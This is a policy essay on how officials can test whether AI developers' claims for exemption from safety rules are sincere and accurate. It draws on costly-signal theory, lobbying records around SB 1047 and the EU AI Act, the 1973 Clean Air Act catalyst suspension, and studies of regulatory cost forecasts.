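Two experiments suggest that some people do believe the replacement argument, even though it is very convenient for the person making it. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered students €10 if they agreed to the killing of a healthy young mouse. When students decided alone, 45.9% took the money. In another version, one student, the seller, was responsible for the mouse and bargained with a buyer over how to split €20. If they agreed, the mouse died. In this version, 72.2% of sellers accepted €10 or less. In a market with nine sellers and seven buyers, the figure was 75.9%.

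The replacement argument explains little of this difference. Most of the increase had already appeared in the version where a seller dealt with a single buyer and could save the mouse by refusing. Sharing the guilt with a partner, or concentrating on the price, may have mattered more.

Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber tested the excuse more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). They put students in groups of eight who chose at the same time, and all eight mice died if any student took the money. The share who took it rose from about 46% to nearly 60%. Students who thought the outcome was unlikely to depend on their own choice were more willing to take the money. The researchers checked these beliefs against those of observers with no money at stake.

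The students were also right. If each of the other seven had a 46% chance of taking the money, the chance that all seven refused was only about 1%. But eight students deciding separately would have killed about four mice on average, while groups of eight killed all their mice almost every time. People who act on the replacement argument can therefore be sincere and correct, and still together cause the harm that each of them calls inevitable. Unlike the students, AI developers can talk to one another and ask for a rule that binds them all.

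### Why free statements carry little information

A developer gains from an exemption whether or not its reasons are true. Suppose that 30 of every 100 proposed rules would make a developer lose its lead, and that it objects to 28 of those 30 and to 56 of the other 70. Then 28 of its 84 objections are correct, so an objection should raise an official's estimate that a rule would have this effect from 30% to just 33%. If the developer objected to only seven of the other 70 rules, 28 of its 35 objections, or 80%, would be correct. An objection is therefore more informative when it comes from a developer that often accepts rules without objecting.

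Mentioning China is an especially easy way to win support in Washington. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats. Those groups had privileged access to information and a narrow interest in competitive policies. Frontier developers have both, though the resemblance doesn't prove that they are exaggerating.

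### What makes a signal costly?

A statement is more believable if it would be expensive for someone who didn't mean it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions*. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it breaks its word. It distinguishes four types, which a developer asking for an exemption could use as follows:

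| Type | When the sender pays | CSET's example | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public commitment | A promise to test models | Publish a forecast of the delay and promise to drop its objection if the forecast is wrong |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building test facilities | Pay for an independent study before the vote |
| Installment costs | Over time | Continuing verification of AI systems | Let an auditor check its safeguards every year |
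| Reducible costs | At the start, though later conduct can offset them | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | Build a cheaper safeguard that it could later sell |

An offer can show that a developer means what it says if making it would cost an insincere developer more than a sincere one. Suppose an exemption is worth $50 million to a developer, which offers in return to pay $100 million if an auditor finds that a similar rule in another state caused less than a month's delay. A sincere developer that sees a 10% chance of having to pay expects to pay $10 million and gain $40 million overall. A bluffer that sees an 80% chance expects to pay $80 million and lose $30 million overall, so it won't make the offer. If each instead won the exemption by spending $20 million on advertising, both would gain $30 million. Political spending, such as the more than $100 million raised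 by Leading the Future, therefore shows how much donors want something, but not whether their reasons are true.

Even the pledge to pay $100 million would show only what the developer believes, because a developer that had sincerely misjudged the delay would make the same offer and lose the money.

Real signals are also harder to read than invented ones. *Decoding Intentions*, co-written by someone who was on OpenAI's board at the time, counted Anthropic's delay of the first Claude as an installment cost. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, describes how Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, and gave selected technology partners access so that they could prepare their defenses. Anthropic gave up sales, but the announcement also advertised how powerful its model was. CSET's *Summary of Decoding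 Intentions* warns that companies may see such costs differently from governments.

A signal can lose its meaning when everyone sends it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a signal's meaning depends on how a community uses it. A published safety policy set Anthropic apart in 2023, but large developers in California must now publish one by law, so having a policy is no longer much evidence of a company's intentions.

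Costly signals may also fail when the stakes grow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could feign restraint until it had a decisive advantage, and a sincere one could change its aims or its leaders. Developers present similar problems. A company that gives up a few months of revenue today might not give up a lasting lead worth trillions of dollars, and the executives who made a promise may leave before it becomes expensive to keep.

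### Does the claim name a provision and a cost?

Officials rarely receive an offer as clear as a $100 million pledge, so they have to judge sincerity from what developers say and do. They can start by checking how specific a claim is. If a developer names a provision and estimates its cost, critics can try to refute the claim. Some opponents of SB 1047 named a problem. Fortune reported in July 2024 that they objected to the bill regulating models instead of their uses, and feared that developers would be liable for what customers did after modifying a model.

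OpenAI can be very specific when it asks the government for something. In an October submission to the White House, Lehane (2025) wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. He asked for a target of 100 gigawatts a year and named the parts of environmental law he wanted officials to apply faster. Critics can check those figures and argue about each change. OpenAI's 2024 warning about engineers leaving California contained no comparable detail.

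Specific claims can still be false. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A small company's claim can also be vague but true, because the company may see that a law will be a burden but lack the staff to estimate the cost.

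### Does the speaker apply the argument consistently?

A developer that believes its premise should accept what follows from it in other areas. OpenAI's proposals for a national AI plan, which Lehane (2025) sent to the White House in March 2025, cover state laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in them, and every policy proposal referred to the rivalry in some way. On copyright, Lehane warned that if Chinese developers had unlimited access to data and American ones lost the right to train on copyrighted works, "the race for AI is effectively over".

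The frequent mentions of China could be sincere, since data, electricity and chips all matter if China is close behind. Lehane also wanted to keep strict controls on chip exports to China, and suggested security conditions for data centers in allied countries that would have put some burden on OpenAI. But a company so worried about Chinese theft might also have asked for binding security rules at home. Lehane instead proposed that American developers work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", with relief from state laws for those who took part.

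Transformer found the same pattern across the industry. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by his company, Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Palantir and Scale AI cited competition with China in arguing for more military spending on AI, and each won large defense contracts.

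In all these cases, the argument supported something the speaker or its funder wanted. This suggests that interests influence when companies bring up China, but not that the companies invented the threat, and Transformer accepts that some are true believers. Transformer's own main funder has close links with Anthropic, which competes with several of the companies Transformer criticizes.

A developer's inconsistency is weaker evidence of insincerity than it may seem, because honest people change their minds when the facts change, and a professional lobbyist can repeat one message for years without believing it.

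### Do private and public positions match?

Developers have less reason to posture when they don't expect the public to see what they say. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman urged Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. The following month, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that Time had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In a seven-page paper from September 2022, OpenAI had asked officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" under the EU's AI Act, because that category carried strict transparency and human oversight requirements.

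OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for human work. It recommended relying on the draft's labeling rules instead. The European Parliament approved a version without the amendment in June 2023. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter requirements, so OpenAI may not have caused the change.

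OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its views, that the draft had changed a lot since then, and that it supported the goal of safe AI. It had also backed the separate, lighter duties for powerful general-purpose models that Parliament adopted. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of hypocrisy, because someone can want licenses for the most powerful systems and still think GPT-3 doesn't belong in the high-risk category. The lobbying also began before ChatGPT existed.

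Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said that OpenAI called its own safety measures industry-leading but objected when lawmakers tried to make such measures a legal minimum. An unnamed Commission source said that OpenAI didn't tell officials what good regulation would look like when they met in June 2022. A company can easily support regulation in general, so its private objections to particular duties are better evidence of what it wants.

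Private remarks can also be evidence of sincerity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes reporters who had background conversations with President Biden's senior officials. The officials were blunter there than in public, and said that every move was meant to keep China from winning. They seem to have believed in the race, though they knew the journalists might publish their views without their names.

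This test requires records that outsiders often lack. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), lobbying reportedly cut the pre-release period in the June 2026 order on voluntary testing from 90 days to 30. Unless someone names the lobbyists, outsiders cannot compare what they asked for with what their employers said in public.

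### Would a milder remedy satisfy the speaker?

A company that complains about inconsistent state laws should accept one uniform law with the same duties. If it refuses, it probably objects to the duties themselves. Officials can check this by making a concrete offer, such as a draft federal rule with the same tests and deadlines as the state bill, and asking the company for a yes or no.

Support for a uniform federal rule is weaker evidence of sincerity if the rule has little chance of passing. A company can endorse federal regulation in general terms, expect Congress to do nothing, and benefit from years of delay at the state level. Agreeing to follow the state rule until a federal one took effect would show more commitment. A company may also have a good reason to refuse a milder remedy, for instance if both versions of the rule require a test that doesn't work.

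### What does the speaker do when the argument goes against its interests?

Export controls on chips help test whether companies and officials who cite China mean what they say, because the controls hurt some American businesses and help others. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed tightening them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which buy chips and compete with Chinese developers, want restrictions. Each company's view of how to beat China matches its commercial position. Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies based in China loses it customers, so it is better evidence that Anthropic means what it says.

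David Sacks praised President Trump for revoking Biden's AI order, saying the order had held back American companies regardless of whether China would restrain its own. He also favors selling chips to China. He isn't simply contradicting himself, because he says winning means having the world run on American technology. Several officials in the Trump administration also doubt that human-level AI is near, and if there is no race to reach it first, denying China chips matters less.

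But that view also weakens one objection to safety requirements. If the race is a contest for customers over many years, a few days of testing before a release will hardly decide it. If it's a sprint to build the first human-level system, a few days matter more, but so does selling China the chips it would need to build one. Sacks could fairly reply that heavy regulation slows the spread of American products, but that is a weak argument against cheap tests.

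An argument that serves someone's interests may still be sincere, because people often choose jobs and investments that fit what they already believe. Acting against one's interests is stronger evidence of sincerity, but only if the person actually loses something by it, and an outsider may not see every benefit.

### OpenAI's letter about SB 1047

Scott Wiener's claim that OpenAI's 2024 letter didn't criticize a single provision of his bill is literally false. In the letter, Jason Kwon cited the bill's requirement that developers write safety and security protocols, the power it gave the attorney general to enforce them, and the new Board of Frontier Models it would create inside a state agency. He objected to giving state agencies these roles because he thought federal agencies had more expertise.

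Wiener was right about what the bill required developers to do. Kwon didn't object to any test, to the shutdown requirement or to the $100 million threshold, and wrote that OpenAI supported the intent behind some provisions. But according to Silicon Republic, Wiener also claimed that OpenAI had acknowledged the bill was workable. Kwon didn't write that, and not criticizing a requirement isn't the same as saying that one can meet it.

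Kwon was much vaguer about talent than about jurisdiction. He relied partly on Zoe Lofgren, who warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". Her second warning was more plausible, because a company could avoid the law by withholding models from California but not by moving its headquarters. Kwon didn't say that OpenAI was considering withholding models. In her letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren says she rarely comments on state legislation, which gives her view some weight, though her district is in Silicon Valley.

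OpenAI did suggest federal regulation as an alternative. But Kwon said the federal bills he named would support a government safety institute, give researchers access to computing resources and expand AI education. He didn't say that any of them would require developers to test their models. Seven months later, Lehane proposed to the White House that cooperation be voluntary and that participants get relief from laws such as SB 1047. A new president had taken office by then, and OpenAI may have asked for what it thought it could get. Still, an official who had taken the 2024 letter as a promise of binding federal rules would have been disappointed.

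Kwon may well have believed that engineers would leave, but the letter suggests that he cared more about who regulated OpenAI than about any particular duty. Lawmakers therefore had good reason to take his argument about federal expertise more seriously than his prediction about talent.

### Did Anthropic and OpenAI call for regulation to protect themselves?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI asked for binding rules, and critics accused them of trying to shut out competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September report by Mozilla, which estimated that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Many of these open-weight models come from China, and they cost customers less to run. In July OpenAI and Anthropic had warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models.

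Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the companies' requests to slow development "very suspicious". She thinks they have both safety concerns and commercial worries. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said that many of their views on safety were "very genuinely held", but warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

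The requests are at least specific. Amodei proposed a waiting period of a set number of days, and OpenAI endorsed four California bills by number on September 9, as Nair reported for the news site Forkast. One bill would require independent risk assessments, and another would set standards for AI auditors. Two years earlier, OpenAI had wanted states to leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government.

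OpenAI has been inconsistent, supporting licensing in 2023, voluntary cooperation in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2026. The 2026 change came around the time its own models broke into Hugging Face, which could make an honest company reconsider. But cheaper rivals were also catching up, so the timing alone can't show whether OpenAI changed its mind about safety or wanted to slow its competitors. A better test will be whether it still supports these rules when they delay one of its own products and the public has forgotten the break-in.

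Anthropic has been more consistent about legislation than about its own conduct. It supported SB 53 and opposed the moratorium on state laws. But a critic whose argument appears in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier forward. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. The critic says the company never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

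The companies' proposals would affect different businesses, and it's useful to ask who would pay for each one:

| Proposal | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|
| A 60- to 90-day wait before using a powerful new model to build its successor | Developers at the frontier, including Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Outside evaluators working inside developers | Large developers, if the rule exempts small ones |
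| Limits on China's access to advanced chips | Chinese developers and American chip companies |
| A threshold of 10^25 computing operations, which Sacks says Anthropic's lobbyists want | Smaller companies that current laws don't cover |
| Child-safety rules for companion chatbots | Companies without such protections |

The waiting period is hard to explain as an attempt to shut out rivals, because it would slow the leaders first and give others time to catch up. The lower threshold is much easier to explain that way, if Sacks's account is accurate. A $5 million annual audit would cost a company earning $40 billion a year about 0.01% of its revenue, but would cost one earning $100 million 5%. Anthropic could answer Sacks by publishing its lobbying papers, or by supporting a higher threshold or public money for small companies' audits.

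OpenAI has supported the child-safety bill, SB 1119, since August. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the bill builds on measures it had long advanced through its own products, so the law would probably cost OpenAI less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. That gives OpenAI a commercial reason to support the bill, but if the measures protect children, the competitor should have them too.

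In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 also made this charge, telling Fortune that the bill could concentrate power in a few rich technology companies, even though OpenAI, one of the largest developers, opposed it. OpenAI may have misjudged its own interests, or it may have expected the costs to outweigh any advantage over smaller rivals. Either way, officials can't tell whom a rule would help just from who supports it.

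Whether a rule is a good idea doesn't depend on the sincerity of its supporters or opponents. Amodei may completely believe in his waiting period, but it could still be too short to catch a dangerous model or long enough to give up much of America's lead. Sacks may mainly want to protect the companies he favors, but if he is right about the threshold, start-ups would still face the audit bills.

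## How do officials test a claim for exemption, and how accurate were such claims in other industries?

Under a formal exemption procedure, a company is supposed to get relief only if it can produce evidence, whereas a developer that writes to a governor can get what it wants without any. The law lists what the applicant must prove, and often sets a deadline for the decision and a limit on the relief. In a well-documented example, American carmakers used such a procedure in the Clean Air Act of 1970 to ask for an extra year to meet new emission limits.

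### The carmakers' request for another year

Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from 1975 models by at least 90% compared with the 1970 limits. No company could yet do this, and Congress meant the deadline to "force the state of the art". As an escape hatch, it let companies ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year. The D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the appeals court ruling that followed, sets out the four findings the agency's head had to make before he could agree:

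1. **Public interest:** the suspension was essential to the public interest, or to public health and welfare.
2. **Good faith:** the company had made all good faith efforts to meet the limits.
3. **Technology:** the company had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough to meet the deadline.
4. **Independent study:** neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information indicated that the technology was available.

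The first criterion is whether the benefits of relief outweigh its harms, so a company could be honest and correct about its difficulties and still be refused. The second tests the company's sincerity by looking at what it did. The third and fourth test accuracy, the third using the company's evidence and the fourth using someone else's.

Volvo applied in March 1972, and Ford, Chrysler, General Motors and the truck maker International Harvester soon followed. Their evidence looked strong. Carmakers and their suppliers had run 500 test cars, but only one met the limits, and no car had met them over the required 50,000 miles.

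William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, nevertheless refused all the applications in May. He predicted that the companies could succeed in time by improving the catalyst, a device that converts pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. His staff estimated how a car would perform at the end of its life from a measurement near the beginning:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

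The result depended heavily on the deterioration factor. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, the EPA used an average of 0.80, which implies that emissions fall as the car ages, while the Academy used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor, passing the limit of 0.41, but 0.75 grams under the Academy's, failing it. The EPA never explained why there should be no deterioration, and it based its predictions for the three largest companies on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

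### Who had to prove what

In February 1973 the court sent the case back to Ruckelshaus and divided the burden of proof. The companies had to produce test results because they had them, and they had done so. If the EPA wanted to rebut those results with a forecast, it had to show that its forecasting method was reliable, because it had designed the method.

The court decided how strong the companies' evidence had to be by comparing the harm from two possible mistakes. If Ruckelshaus wrongly refused a suspension, car production, on which about one job in seven depended, might fall sharply. If he wrongly granted one, Americans would drive somewhat dirtier cars for a year. The court thought the second mistake would do "relatively modest" harm, because the 1974 limits already required hydrocarbon emissions to be 80% below those of uncontrolled cars. It therefore required the companies to show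 only that the technology was more likely than not to be unavailable.

The same reasoning could favor the opposite result for frontier AI. If a safety requirement would delay a developer by a few days and might prevent a catastrophe, wrongly granting an exemption is the worse mistake, and the developer should have to meet a higher standard of proof. If the requirement would cause a long delay and reduce risk only slightly, the court's answer would fit better.

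An EPA official had argued at the hearings that a wrongful refusal was easier to correct, since the agency could relax the limits later. The court replied that relaxing them late would hurt the company that had prepared best. Ford seemed to be ahead in emission control. If it equipped its factories to meet the limits and the government then relaxed them for a rival that was not ready, Ford would be left with more expensive cars that drove worse. An AI developer that slows down to meet a safety requirement runs the same risk if an official excuses its competitors at the last minute.

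The court avoided a similar unfairness when International Harvester asked for relief for its own vehicles. Exempting only that company would have let it sell cheaper, better-performing trucks than competitors that had complied. The judges instead ruled that Congress had not meant the strict limits to cover any manufacturer's light trucks.

The court also saw a problem with the deadline. The Act gave the EPA 60 days to decide, and Ruckelshaus met it, but his staff published the technical appendix more than two months later. The companies therefore could not challenge his method until they were in court. Chief Judge David Bazelon, who agreed with the result, wrote that he didn't know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations" to judge the method. He would have let the companies cross-examine witnesses and challenge the agency's assumptions beforehand, even if that took another 30 days. The short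 deadline had not saved time, since the court's decision came nine months after the refusal.

### The second decision

Ruckelshaus held another two weeks of hearings and decided again on April 11, 1973. His reasons appear in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). The technology had improved in the meantime. Six cars from General Motors' latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles, and three of them met the limits at the end. His staff recalculated, this time keeping only predictions that they could make with 95% confidence:

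| Company | Share of sales that could meet the limits |
|---|---|
| General Motors | At least 93% |
| Ford | 55% |
| American Motors | 26% |
| International Harvester | 26% |
| Chrysler | None |
| Whole industry | At least 66% |

All the carmakers had said the technology was not ready. On these figures, the claim was nearly wrong for General Motors and could well have been right for Chrysler, so an official who accepted or rejected it for the whole industry would have misjudged at least one company.

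Ruckelshaus was more worried about production. The industry would have to fit catalysts to about ten million cars in one year, using factories that had skipped many of their usual trials. He wrote that if carmakers alone had predicted trouble, "I might well discount that testimony", because they had an obvious interest in predicting it. But a company that made catalyst components gave the same warning in the strongest terms, and another supplier agreed less emphatically. He gave their evidence weight because a delay would lose them sales.

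He found other predictions less convincing. Carmakers had reported that 10% to 20% of catalysts failed in tests, and Chrysler put its own rate as high as 40%. Many of these "failures" were physical damage that had little effect on emissions. Chrysler had photographed one badly melted catalyst as a dramatic example, but it still removed 70% of the hydrocarbons and 90% of the carbon monoxide. Chrysler also estimated that refining suitable gasoline would add four cents to the price of a gallon. A better-documented study found that production costs would rise by less than a quarter of a cent per gallon.

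Ruckelshaus granted the suspension with conditions. He set temporary national limits at about half the 1974 limits, which he thought most models could meet without catalysts. In California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, he set stricter limits that would require catalysts on all passenger cars. This let companies learn to mass-produce catalysts before they had to fit them everywhere. It was the kind of milder remedy that the fifth premise of the competitive argument concerns. Ford and General Motors got less than they had applied for, but much of what they said they needed.

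### A good-faith test that nobody dared to fail

Chrysler came close to failing the second criterion. A catalyst maker, Engelhard, testified that Chrysler had refused to buy from it partly because Engelhard had spoken too forcefully at the 1972 hearings. The EPA subpoenaed six volumes of Chrysler's documents and held two more days of hearings.

The documents showed that Engelhard's catalyst had by far the best test record. But in September 1972 Chrysler chose Universal Oil Products, a supplier whose catalysts of that type it had never tried in a vehicle. The choice appears to have changed the price of a finished car by about $5. Relative to sales, Chrysler also spent about a third as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors. Ruckelshaus concluded that Chrysler had sacrificed some technical progress to save money.

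He still found that Chrysler had acted in good faith, though "with serious reservations". He wanted a very high degree of certainty before finding bad faith, because that could have forced the company to close in 1975 and hurt workers and suppliers who had nothing to do with its choice of catalyst. The severity of the penalty thus made it hard to use against Chrysler. A fine, or stricter temporary limits for Chrysler alone, might have been easier to impose.

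Chrysler's case also shows why a procedure needs both kinds of test. Its claim that it couldn't meet the limits may have been accurate partly because it had tried less hard than the other companies. An AI developer that puts off building a safeguard can truthfully say at the deadline that the safeguard isn't ready. Officials could detect the delay only from records of the developer's past spending and decisions, and without the power to subpoena those records, they would have to rely on the developer's own account.

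### What happened afterwards

The court had called the 1976 limits an absolute judgment of Congress and warned that one suspension would not justify another. But by early 1975 carmakers had asked the EPA for more time to meet the 1977 limits. That January President Gerald Ford proposed freezing the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits at California's then-current levels for five years, in return for a promise to improve fuel economy by 40%, according to the Congressional Record. In June the White House (1975) justified a revised proposal by citing fuel savings and newly recognized health risks from catalysts.

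Congress, which was not bound by the EPA's one-year cap, eventually moved the full limit for hydrocarbons to 1980 models and the one for carbon monoxide to 1981. Most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalysts anyway, many more than Ruckelshaus had expected his national limits to require. This counts against the prediction that the industry couldn't introduce catalysts quickly, though his conditions may have helped it prepare.

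### Exemptions for unusual vehicles and for AI

American car safety law has another exemption procedure, set out in Part 555 of the federal regulations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration uses it to temporarily exempt vehicles from safety standards they can't meet. A company can argue that its vehicle is as safe overall as one that complies, or that an exemption would help it test a new safety feature or sell a low-emission vehicle. These exemptions last up to two years and cover at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months.

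A manufacturer that makes no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can instead claim substantial economic hardship and get an exemption of up to three years. It has to show that it tried to comply in good faith, and submit its accounts with projected figures for how they would look if the agency refused.

Nuro, which makes small delivery robots with no room for a driver, applied in October 2018 for permission to leave out mirrors and a normal windshield. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration agreed in February 2020 and allowed up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. Sixteen months was a long wait for a start-up, but the cap would have kept the number of dangerous vehicles small if the agency had been wrong about the design.

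Under Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, an AI company that wanted a waiver from a federal rule would have to show that the benefits of its product outweigh the risks to health, safety and consumers. The agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to review the application, with a possible extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the White House science office would presume it had no objection. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and Congress has not enacted it.

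| Procedure | Burden of proof | Time limit for a decision | Cap on relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act of 1970 | The company, then the EPA for any forecast it used in reply | 60 days | One year |
| Part 555 | The company | None fixed | Two years and 2,500 vehicles a year, or three years for hardship; renewable |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | The company, unless the agency misses its deadline | 90 days for the agency's review | Two years, renewable up to four times |

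Cruz's bill would presume that a company had made its case if the agency didn't finish reviewing the application by the deadline. That could easily happen if an agency with a handful of AI specialists received a thousand-page application from a company with hundreds. The EPA met a shorter deadline in 1972, but a court then rejected its rushed analysis. A better rule might be to extend the deadline once and refuse the application if the agency still can't decide, though companies would fairly object that the agency could then block an application by doing nothing.

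The bill also has no obvious counterpart to the cap of 2,500 vehicles. An official could limit how many people use an exempted AI product, but that would protect less against a frontier model that is dangerous inside the company. Since the waivers would cover federal rules, they wouldn't relieve a developer of duties under a state law such as California's SB 53.

### The request for an antitrust waiver

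In September 2026 AI companies were seeking relief from competition law rather than from a safety requirement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival developers could coordinate on safety without being accused of collusion. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies doubted the idea because it might strengthen the largest developers.

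Antitrust officials mostly replied that companies could already do what they said they wanted, in statements collected by Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited any frontier developer with a concern to come in and said "they would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who held the job before, said genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was more suspicious, saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging".

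Companies can already describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and receive a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The government also issued a policy statement in 2014 that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks, such as the signatures of malicious software. Woodward alluded to that statement as a possible model for AI, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance.

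These procedures work best for narrow plans. Two developers that tell each other about a newly discovered way to break a model's safeguards are acting much like companies that share details of a cyberattack. An agreement to delay new models is closer to what antitrust law forbids, because competitors would be limiting output together. A letter or policy statement also binds only the agency that issues it, so a private company could still sue, although courts may find the document persuasive.

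The officials' answer works for shared testing and warnings but is incomplete for a joint slowdown, which some of the companies want most. The companies could settle part of the dispute by submitting a specific plan to the department for review. If the department approved it, they would need no waiver for that plan, and if it refused, Congress would have a concrete example of something useful that the law prevents. A law imposing the same waiting period on every developer would avoid the problem altogether, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement with each other.

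### How well did cost predictions hold up?

Once a rule is in force, researchers can compare what it cost with what people predicted. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) did this for 25 rules on pollution and workplace safety. Most were American federal rules, four were from California, and three were from other countries. The researchers counted a prediction as accurate if the later figure fell within the prediction's stated margin of error or within 25% of the prediction.

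| What the agency predicted | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Predictions of total cost were therefore too high six times as often as they were too low. But these forecasts came from regulators, who have less reason than companies to exaggerate. Harrington and colleagues also cite a 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which found that the EPA's forecasts of spending on pollution control ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Before Congress limited sulfur dioxide from power plants in 1990, some industry estimates of the cost reached $1,500 per ton removed. By the late 1990s, a permit to emit a ton cost about $150.

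An even larger error concerned hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical that had contaminated cattle. Officials expected that a limit of 0.5 parts per million would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the government set that limit, farmers found ways to reduce the contamination and had to destroy only three cows.

Companies often find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, a 2011 EPA working paper, says the most widely credited explanation for errors in cost predictions is the failure to account for such innovation. Power companies discovered, for example, that many boilers could burn much more low-sulfur coal than engineers had thought. Agencies were especially likely to overestimate the costs of rules that used permits or charges and let companies choose how to cut pollution. They did so for seven of the eight such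 rules in the sample.

A rule can also cost less than expected because companies ignore it. Industry spent far less than forecast on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many plants didn't fully comply. Agencies also overestimated how much pollution there was to remove, so the rules achieved less as well as costing less. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), the published version of the study, again cites both explanations.

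Rulemaking also pushes cost estimates upward. Agencies often soften a rule just before finalizing it without recalculating its cost, and some publish the highest plausible figure instead of the most likely one. Companies submit most of the comments on a rule's details. In a set of water pollution rules from the 1970s, the EPA loosened the requirements and raised its cost estimates between the first draft and the final version.

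An industry's cost estimate can look exaggerated in hindsight because the rule was delayed. Suppose a company says that a rule would cost $100 million, and its protests postpone the rule for three years. In that time engineers invent a cheaper method, and compliance ends up costing $20 million. The original estimate may still have been accurate for the original date. Harrington and colleagues think this may have happened with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because companies worked hard on substitutes during the two years when the EPA was preparing its rule.

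The study also covers only direct costs, such as equipment and maintenance. It leaves out managers' time, disrupted production and abandoned investment, which resemble the "coordination friction" that Strange Loop Canon says Scott Alexander underestimated for AI. Two economic models meant to include wider effects estimated the long-run cost of regulation at 30% to 50% above companies' direct spending.

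The evidence on past cost estimates is still thin, and the sample isn't random, since it includes only rules that someone chose to study afterwards. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) drew on peer-reviewed studies of only 13 significant EPA rules. Most of those studies examined how companies had complied, and only some covered the cost per unit. This record justifies asking a developer how it arrived at its estimate and whether it assumed that today's methods would never improve, but not automatically halving the estimate.

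### The GDPR and the apps that disappeared

Critics predicted that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, would burden small companies and discourage new products, and they were partly right. The law gives people rights over their personal data and requires companies to justify collecting it.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new apps. Many of the apps that left had few users, so losing them mattered less than one might expect from their number. The fall in new apps was the greater loss, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will become popular. They estimated that in the long run the law would reduce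 the value people get from apps by about a third, not counting what they gain from better privacy.

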